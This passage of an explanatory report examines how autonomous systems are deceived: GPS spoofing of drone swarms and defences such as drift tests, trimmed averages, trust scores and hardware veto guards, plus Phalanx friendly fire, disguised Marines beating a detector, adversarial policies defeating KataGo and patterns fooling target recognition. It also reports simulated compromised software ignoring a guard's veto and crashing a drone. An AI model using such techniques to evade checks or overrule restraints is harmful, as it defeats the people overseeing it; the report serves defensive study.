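Other researchers had flown 30 real drones with the Vicsek algorithm, but without spoofing. Yao and colleagues had no GPS transmitter, so they changed the position readings in software. They also did not simulate wind.

Both algorithms avoided collisions using GPS positions alone, which is the most important simplification. A drone with a camera or a laser rangefinder could have detected the tree and might have turned away. The results therefore apply to swarms that rely on shared GPS positions to avoid collisions, and provide little evidence about better-equipped ones. Losing GPS has crashed real drones, though, and Yao and colleagues cite a light show in Hong Kong where jamming brought down 46.

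### Putting avoidance first

The Vicsek algorithm prioritizes staying in formation over avoiding obstacles, and every failure the tools found in it was a collision with the obstacle. The Olfati-Saber algorithm prioritizes avoidance but failed in more missions, so reversing the priority would not necessarily make a swarm safer.

The swarm failed in different ways. In some missions, the false position pulled a drone toward an obstacle, where other drones hemmed it in and it stopped. Another drone then flew into the stopped drone. In other missions, one drone swerved around an obstacle and crossed the path of a drone that was exploring.

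The two failure rates are not directly comparable because the Olfati-Saber missions had more obstacles and drones could also hit one another. The team also counted a drone that stopped making progress as a failure. Still, the results show that giving avoidance more weight does not remove the problem, since a drone that avoids one object because of false information may move into the way of another.

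Yao and colleagues recommend both tuning the rules' weights to allow for sensor errors and checking GPS against other sensors. The second recommendation looks stronger, because a drone with new weights still acts on a false position.

### Why a filter built for noise can miss a lie

Ordinary GPS errors mostly vary in direction and differ somewhat between drones, so averaging reduces them. A deliberate error can stay in the one direction that causes harm. It can also be small enough that a filter based only on error size cannot distinguish it from noise. A stricter filter would reject many genuine reports.

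A slow drift can also pass the kind of gate that the Navy uses on radar reports. Suppose an object is stationary, and each false report shifts its reported position by another tenth of the distance that the gate allows. The software averages each report with its own prediction to update its estimate. No report is more than a fifth of the permitted distance from the prediction, so the gate accepts them all. After 20 reports, the estimate is wrong by almost twice the permitted distance.

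A better test uses the gaps between prediction and report over time. Random gaps are equally likely to fall on either side, so the chance that 20 in a row fall on the same side is 2 × 0.5²⁰, or about one in 500,000. In practice, noise partly hides a slow drift, and some errors not caused by an attack also persist, such as those from signals reflecting off a building.

Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, ran a test of this kind on data from simulated flights. The test detected a slow drift in all 20 flights at each speed they tried, while the autopilot's built-in alarms did not go off. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten flights without spoofing. The swarm can learn from an alarm that something is wrong, but not where the drones really are.

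### Dropping the highest and lowest reports

Several drones can protect a shared estimate by ignoring extreme reports. Suppose five neighbours report the distance to the same landmark as 10, 11, 10, 9 and 60 metres. The mean is

(10 + 11 + 10 + 9 + 60) / 5 = 20

which is far from what any honest drone measured. Dropping the highest and the lowest gives

(10 + 11 + 10) / 3 ≈ 10.3

This trimmed average tolerates one false report. If that report survives the trimming, it must fall between two honest ones, so it cannot move the average far. But if two neighbours falsely report 60 and the others report 10, 10 and 11, trimming one report from each end leaves 10, 11 and 60, with a mean of 27. Trimming two from each end leaves only 11, but three false reports out of five would defeat that too. A drone needs at least 2F + 1 reports to tolerate F false ones.

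The swarm must meet a stricter condition for all its drones to agree. According to *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012), trimming F reports from each end works with up to F liars among each drone's neighbours if the network is "(2F+1)-robust", meaning that for any two separate groups of drones, at least one group contains a drone with 2F + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (2012) points out that a large swarm can tolerate more than F liars in total if they are far enough apart, because the limit applies to each neighbourhood.

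Drones that trim outlying reports may never agree, even if each has many links and none misreports its estimate. For example, ten drones could form two groups of five, with each drone linked to its whole group and to one drone in the other. One group starts with an estimate of 10 and the other with 20. Each drone receives four reports that match its own estimate and one that does not. It discards the outlier and keeps its estimate, so the groups never agree. Trimming can also discard the only correct report, for instance when one drone detects a change before the others do.

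Checking the condition takes a lot of computation. With 15 drones there are about 7 million pairs of groups to compare, and with 30 about 100 trillion. The links also change as the drones move. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) cites this difficulty as one reason designers struggle to build the condition into real robots. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) treats the stricter condition as the tradeoff for using a rule simple enough for each member to apply by itself.

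### When the neighbours share a false source

Trimming does not directly solve the spoofed-drone problem, because only drone A reports A's position and there is no other report to compare it with. Yao and colleagues argue that methods for reaching agreement despite dishonest members do not help either, because every drone receives the same false position and the swarm already agrees on it.

The neighbours need to measure A's position themselves. In *SwarmRaft* (2025), drones compare the distances implied by their reported positions with the distances they have measured, and replace positions that do not fit. In simulations of 3 to 17 drones, this reduced the average error even when nearly half the swarm was spoofed. An offset can still go undetected if it is no larger than the error in the measured distances.

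The check fails completely if every drone's position is wrong by the same amount. If b is the shared error, the gap between two reported positions is

(x₁ + b) − (x₂ + b) = x₁ − x₂

so all the distances remain correct. Trimming fails for the same reason. If the five neighbours all add 50 metres to honest measurements of 10, 11, 10, 9 and 10, the trimmed average is 60, and their close agreement makes it look reliable. This is a correlated failure, in which many units fail together because they share the same flaw.

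Park and Yoo simulated a slow drift of this kind. Two existing methods, which compare positions with distances, detected it barely better than chance. In 20 runs with eight simulated drones, the whole group moved about 10 metres off course without setting off any built-in alarms.

The proposed remedy was to give half the drones a position reference that did not depend on GPS, such as a camera that recognises known landmarks. The swarm's shape can then be worked out from the measured distances, and its location from the references. The four drones without references could be located to within about 0.4 metres. At least three drones, not in a straight line, need uncompromised references, and these must outnumber the compromised ones. In a separate test, the error was 0.3 metres with a quarter of the references compromised but 2.3 metres with half. The simulated camera worked well only within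 a few metres of its expected position, beyond which it lost track of the landmarks.

It is unclear how easily an enemy could shift a whole swarm together. In *GNSS-WASP*, Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues (2025) spoofed two receivers at once and kept the distance between them correct to within a metre on average. Park and Yoo assumed a perfect shared error for their larger swarms and did not test whether anyone could produce one.

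### Trust scores

Unlike trimming, which considers only the current set of reports, a trust score reflects how reliable each member has been over time. *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes a method in which each drone predicts what a neighbour should be able to see from its position and compares this with what the neighbour reports. Matches raise the neighbour's score, which runs from 0 to 1, and mismatches lower it. The score determines how much weight the neighbour's reports receive.

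If the four neighbours in the landmark example have a score of 0.9 and the one reporting 60 has a score of 0.1, the weighted average is

(0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60) / (4 × 0.9 + 0.1) ≈ 11.4

where 40 is the sum of the four honest reports. This is slightly worse than trimming, but it still works if several members have earned low scores. If the liar has not yet earned a low score, the average is 20 again.

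The scheme needs little radio capacity. Hallyburton and Pajic estimate under 35 kilobits per second for a message describing one tracked object, compared with nearly 500 megabits per second for uncompressed high-definition video. But a drone can check a neighbour only where their views overlap, and a drone with a blocked or failing camera can look compromised. A compromised drone may also behave normally for a while to earn trust. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes combining several members' assessments over time to detect such drones.

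*SHIELD* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested trust scores in simulated swarms of 8 to 32 drones under six types of attack. The system detected over 80 per cent of compromised drones, with false positives under 15 per cent. It also cut human interventions by 53 per cent, because it referred only doubtful cases to an operator.

False positives matter most when few drones are compromised. In a swarm of 32 with two compromised members, a system performing exactly at those limits would flag an average of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 compromised drones and 0.15 × 30 = 4.5 honest ones, so about three in four flagged drones would be honest. Isolating every flagged drone would deprive the swarm of those honest ones, about a seventh of its strength. An enemy could also exploit this by spoofing honest drones until the others stop trusting them.

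### A guard that can refuse a command

The defences described so far try to find the true position. Another approach is to block certain actions in case the software is wrong. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes putting a separate circuit board between each vehicle's controller and its motors. The board can limit or block a command that would, for example, tip the vehicle too far or drive it into something nearby.

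Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, tested a software version of this guard with two simulated drones and a ground vehicle. In one test, compromised software steered a drone toward a building. When the guard sent its veto to that software, the software ignored it and the drone hit the building in all ten runs. When a separate gate enforced the veto, the drone stopped about six metres short in all ten. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 28 per cent, but the contrast strongly supports enforcing the veto outside the software it restrains.

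The guard does not check whether a mission makes sense. When the team inserted forged radar, radio and camera reports of a drone that did not exist, the swarm's software confirmed the threat in all 20 runs. It launched a mission every time the simulated supervisor approved one and never when the supervisor refused. The supervisor's approval was the only barrier to a launch, and the test did not measure whether a real person would have spotted the forgery.

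The guard also has weaknesses. A fault in its clock made healthy sensor readings look old, so it kept the vehicle on the ground. Another clock fault made it keep relying on sensors that had stopped working. In an early version, two drones collided while their guards were running, because each drone had only one forward-looking distance sensor and they approached each other from outside the sensors' view.

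A guard may be the most useful defence against the failure that Yao and colleagues found. Drone B would detect the tree with its own distance sensor and stop, whatever A had reported. But in the Olfati-Saber missions, some collisions happened because one drone stopped and another flew into it. Every drone would therefore need enough room to brake and a guard that detects obstacles in all directions. Neither team has tested a guard against a false position spreading through a swarm.

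## Automatic systems fooled by chaff, disguises and odd moves

A drone that accepts a false GPS position fails because its data are wrong. Automatic systems can also fail when every sensor works properly, if they meet something their designers did not prepare them for. This happened to an American ship's gun in 1991, to a DARPA system for detecting people, and to a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Engineers wrote the gun's rules, the detector learned from examples, and the Go program learned by playing against itself.

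### Three tests for a missile

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship from missiles that have got past its other defences. The US Navy's fact file *MK 15* says the gun can search for, evaluate, track and fire at a target by itself. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) describes the original version as "completely autonomous", though the Navy later connected the gun to wider combat systems on some ships.

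In automatic mode, the software applies three tests to each radar contact, according to the naval weapons site NavWeaps:

1. Is the contact getting closer?
2. Could it hit the ship, given its heading and speed?
3. Is its speed between a set minimum and a set maximum?

The crew can adjust the speed limits by hand. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists the same three tests, but it cites the NavWeaps article and so does not confirm them independently.

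The gun's radar picks up a missile about 10 nautical miles away, and the gun opens fire at about two. An Iraqi Silkworm missile in 1991 flew at 605 knots, so it would have covered the 10 miles in about a minute and the last two in 12 seconds. Simple tests suit such a short time because a radar can measure distance, heading and speed almost at once, and few harmless objects fly straight at a warship as fast as a missile.

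The tests do not identify the object or take account of what lies behind it. SIPRI says identification friend or foe (IFF) is uncommon on guns of this kind, and Phalanx does not use it.

### Chaff from a friendly battleship

On 25 February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi forces in Kuwait, and the frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles away. Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of thin metal strips that reflect radar and can draw a missile off course. Jarrett's Phalanx gun was in automatic mode and fired a short burst at the chaff. Some of the rounds hit Missouri.

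The US Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* gives a former executive officer's estimate that four rounds hit the battleship Missouri. Three bounced off and left dents, while one went through the outer metal and a guest cabin. Nobody was hurt. Missouri was well beyond the gun's effective range of about 1.5 kilometres, but the rounds can travel more than five kilometres, and early versions fired 50 a second.

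Accounts differ on when this happened. The Department of Defense places it during a real attack, in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down a Silkworm. Parken (2023), in *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, places it that afternoon, after Gloucester had left. In his version, another British ship saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned of a missile. Missouri launched chaff in response, so a human false alarm led to the gun's false alarm. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Jarrett (FFG-33)* describes the morning attack in some detail without mentioning the gun, which weakly supports Parken's timing.

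It is also unclear why the gun selected this target. The Department of Defense says that it "malfunctioned", without explaining how. A chaff cloud drifts with the wind, so it should be too slow to pass the third test, but the rocket that carries the chaff is much faster. A list of friendly-fire incidents in Stars and Stripes (1991) records that Jarrett fired at a chaff rocket, and Parken says the chaff came down between the two ships. A rocket flying from Missouri toward Jarrett could have briefly passed all three tests. If that is what happened, the gun worked as designed, and the fault lay in fixed firing criteria that a friendly rocket could meet.

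Leaving the gun in standby can be much worse. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was in standby mode. The gun might not have stopped both missiles, but the chance that it would have was worth the risk of a few dents in a battleship. Manual control doesn't rule out friendly fire either. In 1996 the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. NavWeaps reports that the gun was under manual control and that an officer had ordered it to fire too early.

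### Eight undetected Marines

DARPA's Squad X programme worked on sensors to warn infantry squads of people approaching. Paul Scharre describes one of its trials in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). His source was Phil Root, a DARPA official.

For six days, Marines walked around in front of the system so its software could learn to recognise people. On the seventh day, the team put the robot carrying the sensors in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to touch it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held fir branches in front of him. The pair in the box giggled the whole way, Root recalled in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

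The software was trained to recognise people walking. Its training data had no examples of people somersaulting or moving about in boxes, so it had no basis for classifying those shapes as people. Scharre calls this distributional shift, meaning that a system trained on one kind of data has to interpret another. A human guard who had never seen a box cross a road would still find it suspicious, because he knows that boxes do not move by themselves.

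The published record of this trial consists mainly of one official's recollection, which Scharre reported and news sites then repeated. Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) could not establish the date. These reports describe the methods of only five of the eight Marines and omit how often the system detected people who walked normally and how often it raised false alarms. If the system also missed most people who walked normally, its failure to detect the disguised Marines would be weak evidence that the disguises worked.

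Eight attempts is also a small sample. A system that detected each disguised Marine 30 per cent of the time would still miss all eight in about 6 per cent of such trials (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06). Two pairs moved together, so there were fewer than eight independent attempts.

A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that the trial used an early prototype and that the next experiment exceeded expectations in a much harder setting, but gave no figures. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes a field test with Marines in California, but this was probably a different trial, because it belonged to a separate part of the programme. Scharre said that the result did not represent what AI could do by 2023. The story is stronger evidence of how a trained detector can fail than of the failure rate of current detectors.

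### How a weak player beat KataGo

The evidence from Go is much stronger, because researchers played thousands of games and published the results. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches through possible continuations. Its programmers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before choosing a move.

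KataGo learned by playing itself. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent only against a fixed copy of KataGo and let it query the copy's network to predict the replies, so it learned to beat KataGo without learning to play Go well. The first opponent they trained this way tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. When the team added a rule against early passing, the same opponent lost all 1,000 games.

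A second opponent, trained against the patched program, exploited a weakness that was harder to fix. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring. The method also worked against the unpatched program.

| KataGo's search, in visits per move | Games | Opponent's wins |
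|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million, about 2,400 times as many, takes more than an hour per move on a fast home computer and reduced KataGo's losses by only about a quarter. The loss rate at ten million positions could be off by 12 percentage points because it comes from 50 games.

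The same opponent loses to ordinary club players, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. These results resemble rock-paper-scissors, and a ranking based on KataGo's usual games would not have predicted them.

People could copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the game records and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough that a human professional in its place would almost never lose. Other players used the method against four more programs without needing access to the programs' internal workings. The trained opponent did much worse against programs it had not practised on, winning 6.1 per cent of games against one and 3.5 per cent against another. People presumably did better because they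 understood the idea and could adjust it.

### Retraining against the ring

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which a ring was forming. By May 2023 the original opponent won none of 50 games against KataGo, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits per move. But after more training against the improved KataGo, the opponent used a slightly different ring and won 47 per cent of games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move.

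Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence further and tried two others. In the first, they trained KataGo and the opponent alternately against each other for nine rounds. In the second, they trained a new program that replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the old type judged groups of stones by local patterns and so misjudged large rings.

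They then trained new opponents against each defended program.

| Defence | Visits per move | New opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four of these opponents won with some form of ring. A fifth used an unrelated method that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. This fifth opponent beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched further.

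The vision transformer's losses suggest that the old network type was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds and attacks a large ring, so it can keep misjudging rings without losing training games.

Retraining made KataGo harder to beat. Against the original KataGo, the first ring opponent had won 97 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. One new opponent, trained from an early stage against the winner of the arms race, won 81 per cent at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, even after about 1,400 days of computing on a single graphics processor. In the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders against known attacks. A defender who can update often may therefore make attacks require more computing than many opponents have, although an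 attacker still needs to find only one method that works.

The programs learned narrowly from their examples, so small changes to the stones inside the ring defeated them again. A person can explain the danger to a novice, who then recognises it in any shape.

Published tests of these defences seem to end with the networks of May 2024. Later versions of KataGo may be harder to beat, and as of late 2026 it is unclear whether a newly trained opponent could still beat them. No Go program has yet been publicly shown to withstand such an opponent.

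### Average and worst case

A system's average performance depends on how often each situation occurs in the test:

average = sum of (share of tests × success rate)

Test designers choose the share of each kind of approach a detector faces, but in a conflict the enemy does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three kinds of approach.

| Approach | Share of tests | Detected |
|---|---|---|
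| Walking | 99% | 99% |
| Crawling | 0.9% | 80% |
| Under a box | 0.1% | 0% |

The average detection rate is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 0 = 98.7 per cent. An enemy who discovers the box will use it every time, and the detection rate will then be zero. If engineers improve the detection of walkers to 100 per cent, the average rises to 99.7 per cent and more than three-quarters of the errors disappear, but the system still misses everyone who uses the box.

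Testers may not know about the box. If one approach in 1,000 involves a box, 1,000 approaches drawn at random have a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including none. Wide use is not much better at finding such gaps. Many Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before they did. Most users wanted to play well or study good moves, so they had no reason to try bad ones.

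A system's average performance still matters when nobody is trying to exploit it, as when fog or a bird obscures a camera's view. It may also matter against an enemy with little chance to practise. Wang and colleagues could play KataGo as often as they liked, and training the ring opponent took about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo had needed. An enemy facing a new weapon might get only a few attempts and risk his life on each. But the Marines needed only one day and a box to succeed, and an enemy who captures a drone can study its software for as long as he likes. Pelrine's wins also show that people without a copy of a system can use a method that others found by studying one.

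A Go program is in some ways easier to defend against deception than a weapon. The rules limit the moves available each turn, and the program always has complete and correct information about the board. A battlefield camera has to handle far more variety in shapes, light and weather. However, a Go program has to move or pass every turn, while designers can program a weapon to hold fire and request human help when it meets something unfamiliar, provided it can detect that something is unfamiliar.

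### Deceiving target recognition

Military drones increasingly use trained software to recognise vehicles and people. *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, a 2026 conference paper by Wilson and Donnelly, describes how printed patterns on or near a vehicle can disrupt this software by exploiting details it learned to rely on. The software may miss a tank or mistake it for a civilian vehicle, while a person looking at the same picture may still see a tank. The Marines' box, by contrast, hid the people inside from human eyes too.

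Wilson and Donnelly drew on earlier research, including 2025 work by Xi and colleagues, rather than testing a weapon themselves. Their paper therefore supports the claim that such deception is possible, but not any estimate of how often it would work on a moving drone in bad light. Armed forces have good reasons to keep such results secret.

It is not always clear which weapons use trained recognition. The maker of Russia's KUB attack drone advertises AI that identifies targets, but Wilson and Donnelly cite evidence that the drone may instead follow simple visual contrast. If so, it would be more like Phalanx, with a fixed trigger that retraining could not improve.

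Wilson and Donnelly describe drones that defend against such deception by combining ordinary cameras with infrared, sound and radar sensors. A pattern that confuses a camera may not change a tank's heat or radar reflection. With a microphone, the Squad X robot might have detected the two Marines in the box, because they were giggling.

The benefit depends on how the system combines its sensors. Suppose a camera never detects a person hidden in a box, and a microphone detects one 70 per cent of the time. If either sensor can raise the alarm, the system detects 70 per cent of these people. But if the camera gives two false alarms a night and the microphone gives five, the guards may have to check seven. Requiring both sensors to agree would produce far fewer false alarms, but everyone hidden in a box would get through. A sensible design would let either sensor alert a guard but require both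 to agree before a weapon fires.

Adding a sensor helps little if the enemy can deceive all the sensors. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues did this in simulation by forging radar, radio and camera reports of the same drone.

Better coordination between friendly systems could also have helped Jarrett. The Navy's later Ship Self-Defense System coordinates guns and missiles with decoys such as chaff, according to a technical text hosted by Integrated Publishing. Software that receives the time and location of a decoy launch can avoid treating the decoy as a missile. But Jarrett's gun fired at another ship's chaff, so the ships would have had to share that information within seconds.

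### When a person can check

Human review would probably have defeated the Marines' disguises. A guard with a live picture could have checked each moving object, and the trial did not require an answer within seconds. In Go, even an amateur who knew what to look for could have spotted the ring that KataGo missed. A reviewer can catch a machine's errors without being better than it on average, as long as he makes different mistakes.

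The case for human review of each shot by a Phalanx is much weaker. There are 12 seconds between opening fire and impact, so a five-second review would use more than 40 per cent of the firing time. The reviewer could start earlier, while the missile was still several miles away, but would see much the same radar data as the software. The crew can do more good beforehand, by choosing when to switch on automatic mode and by keeping friendly ships out of the line of fire.

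A reviewer can also overrule a machine that is right. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. SIPRI reports that the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian signal. But the officers were under stress and already believed it was a fighter descending to attack.

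## Iraq's air defences in 1991 and whether people in command are harder to exploit

The officers aboard Vincennes misled themselves, but an enemy can also create false expectations on purpose. The American-led coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait did this to Iraq's air defences in January 1991. People made the decisions in those defences using information from computers, so the attack is a good test of the claim that an early autonomous system is easier to exploit than people in command.

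### A network with its centre in Baghdad

French engineers designed KARI, the computer network that connected Iraq's radars, missile batteries and air bases. The name is "Irak", the French word for Iraq, spelled backwards. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) describes a strict hierarchy. A national centre in Baghdad made the most important decisions. Below it, four sector centres each controlled the aircraft and weapons in one part of the country. Each sector had intercept centres, which directed fighters and missile batteries and collected reports from radar stations and human lookouts. Staff in Baghdad combined these reports and sent the results back down to the batteries and air bases.

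Iraq had about 8,000 anti-aircraft guns and about 500 radars at some 100 sites. It had placed about 4,000 guns and missile launchers around Baghdad alone. The missile batteries depended closely on KARI, while the guns mostly fired barrages in preset directions. From Balloons to Drones' *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM* reports that the guns were designed to operate independently.

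The designers had allowed for some damage by putting the command centres in hardened shelters and letting each one switch between land lines and microwave radio if either failed. But the network faced east toward Iran and west toward Israel, the enemies Iraq expected, and its coverage toward Saudi Arabia was weak. A gap between the western and central sectors led straight to Baghdad. The network could also track only about as many aircraft as a Middle Eastern air force might send.

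### The first night

The coalition had five and a half months to prepare. It gradually increased its flights near the Saudi border until Iraqi controllers were used to seeing tankers, radar planes and fighter patrols there. The coalition also learned from monitoring Iraqi signals that the defences were weakest at about three in the morning, and it chose that hour for its attack on 17 January.

Larry Henry, an Air Force general who helped plan the attack, had studied how Israel deceived and then destroyed Syrian air defences in the Bekaa Valley. He and his colleagues decided to hit the centre of Iraq's defences at once and overload the rest, rather than take the more cautious approach of destroying the outer radars first and working inward. They did not need to destroy every missile battery, because without instructions from above the crews would have to work on their own, which they had hardly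 practised. If the crews were also afraid to switch on their radars, their missiles would be almost useless.

At 2:39 a.m. American helicopters attacked two early-warning radar sites near the border. One site reported the attack, and gunners in Baghdad started firing although their radars showed no aircraft. F-117s, bombers designed to be hard to detect by radar, had already crossed the border. One of them bombed an intercept centre at 2:51. Others soon hit the national centre, the air force headquarters, a sector centre and the buildings that connected Baghdad's telephones to the outside world. The Navy fired 52 cruise missiles at power stations and other targets, which left some command centres on less reliable backup power.

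About an hour after the helicopters struck, a large raid seemed to be approaching Baghdad. Many of the contacts on Iraqi screens were drones circling over the city, and Navy aircraft released another 25 decoys within 20 minutes. Most Iraqi crews had been switching their radars on and off, which gave an attacker no steady signal to follow, but now they kept them on. The number of active radars trying to find targets for weapons rose by 22 per cent, and jamming forced the crews to transmit at higher power.

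The aircraft behind the drones carried HARMs, missiles that home in on radar signals. Navy aircraft fired 51 HARMs, 45 of them at sites chosen beforehand. Air Force F-4Gs, which can locate active radars from the air, fired another 22. Analysts counted ten of those 22 as successes, apparently because the targeted radars stopped transmitting. A radar may stop because a missile has hit it or because its operator has switched it off. Either outcome helped the coalition's bombers, but the figure does not show how many radars the missiles destroyed.

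According to the U.S. Air Force survey, many of the aircraft Iraq claimed to have shot down were also drones and decoys, although the F-4G crews saw no drones hit. Meanwhile, more F-117s bombed the sector and intercept centres, some for the second time that night. Their pilots reported 10 hits from 16 bombs.

### People, centralisation and equipment

The failures had several causes, and some had more than one.

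| What went wrong | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Controllers took the preparations for routine flights | People |
| Leaders expected the bombing to last about a week | People |
| Fighter pilots were poorly trained | People |
| Batteries had little practice at working alone | Centralisation |
| Attacks on a few centres disrupted reports and orders | Centralisation |
| Radars did not reveal the F-117s | Equipment |
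| Coverage toward Saudi Arabia was weak | Equipment |
| Crews revealed their radars by tracking decoys | People and equipment |

Iraqi pilots were badly trained. More than 80 per cent of those sent to France to learn to fly the Mirage fighter failed the course, and Iraq qualified almost all of them anyway. On the first night of the war, American infrared video appeared to show an Iraqi MiG-29 shooting down an Iraqi MiG-23 that had crossed in front of it. Another MiG-29 flew into the ground.

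Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had also misjudged his opponent, predicting that a shepherd in the desert would be able to see a stealth aircraft. Changing the network would not have corrected that belief, and his subordinates had little chance of correcting it in such a hierarchy.

Centralisation, the usual explanation for KARI's collapse, does not fully account for what happened at two of its sector centres. F-117s hit the one at Tallil three times in the first two days. American inspectors later found that the Iraqis could have kept using it, but they had apparently abandoned it, mainly for fear of further attacks, which was a reasonable human decision for the people inside. The northern centre at Kirkuk was out of action for only a few days of the war, yet it could not deal with raids from Turkey, which cost the coalition no aircraft. The survey attributes this to several factors, including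 the coalition's attacks on other air defences. Since a working centre was not enough to save a sector, a less centralised KARI might have lasted longer without shooting down many more aircraft.

The evidence about equipment is mixed too. According to *From Balloons to Drones*, Iraq never used the American HAWK missiles it had captured in Kuwait because nobody had the skill to operate them. But the F-4G crews reported HAWK radar signals near Baghdad on the first night. Both accounts may be true, since switching on a radar is easier than firing a missile with it. Iraq also pulled its mobile SA-6 missiles back to protect selected sites, which left the army at the front without its best air defence weapon.

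The survey's researchers had no Iraqi records, so they inferred much of what happened inside the centres from radio signals, bomb damage and interviews with prisoners. They could be much surer of when radars came on than of why a particular crew switched one on.

The decoys are the closest parallel to fooling a machine. The radars correctly detected objects in the air, and the crews tracked them, as was their job. An automatic battery with the rule "track anything approaching Baghdad" would have done the same. Unlike that battery, though, the crews changed their behaviour afterwards. The commander of the F-4Gs said that Iraqi crews quickly learned that switching on a radar could get them killed. They began to leave their radars off or use them only for moments, and launched missiles without guidance. This made the decoys less effective at drawing out radars, but the coalition no longer needed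 them to do so, because unguided missiles rarely hit anything.

### The case against autonomous weapons

Maschmeyer (2022), in *Subverting Skynet*, argues that autonomous weapons could provide more lethal force at lower cost but are dangerously vulnerable to subversion, which means exploiting flaws in a complex system to make it behave unexpectedly. An enemy might degrade the weapons, disable them or even turn them against their owners. This is possible because an autonomous weapon, like any other computer, does what its program determines.

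By this definition, the decoys over Baghdad subverted a system that still had people in it. Turning a weapon against its owner goes much further. Decoy drones could not have made an Iraqi battery commander shell his own headquarters, but someone who gains control of a weapon's software may be able to choose its targets.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives figures that show why flaws are hard to remove. Ordinary commercial software has about 15 to 50 errors in every 1,000 lines of code, and rigorous testing has in some cases reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. Even at the best of those rates, that would leave

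20,000,000 × 0.1 / 1,000 = 2,000 errors

and at the rate of 0.5 it would leave 10,000. Most would be harmless, and an enemy could reach only some of the rest. But engineers have to find all the dangerous ones, whereas an enemy may need only one.

Scharre's own argument is more about how much damage an autonomous weapon can do before somebody stops it than about how often it fails. The damage depends on the weapon's warhead, ammunition, range and endurance, and on how fast it attacks. He compares two weapons that hunt radars. A HARM flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that the crew launching it has located. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the same flaw made both weapons mistake civilian radars for military ones, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find a civilian radar. A reusable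 drone with several missiles could make the mistake several times in one flight.

He also points out that weapons running the same software are likely to share any flaw in it. He argues that people are more varied. One officer's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of officers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. People can also refuse an order that makes no sense. A crew told over the radio to attack its own side will probably suspect a trick.

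A shared flaw can do serious harm even if no enemy exploits it. On the F-22's first Pacific deployment, the computers of eight fighters shut down as they crossed the International Date Line, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Engineers knew about the line, but their tests had not shown how crossing it would affect the software. Human navigators might have forgotten to change the date, but that mistake would not have disabled the instruments on all eight aircraft.

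### Twenty units, four mistakes

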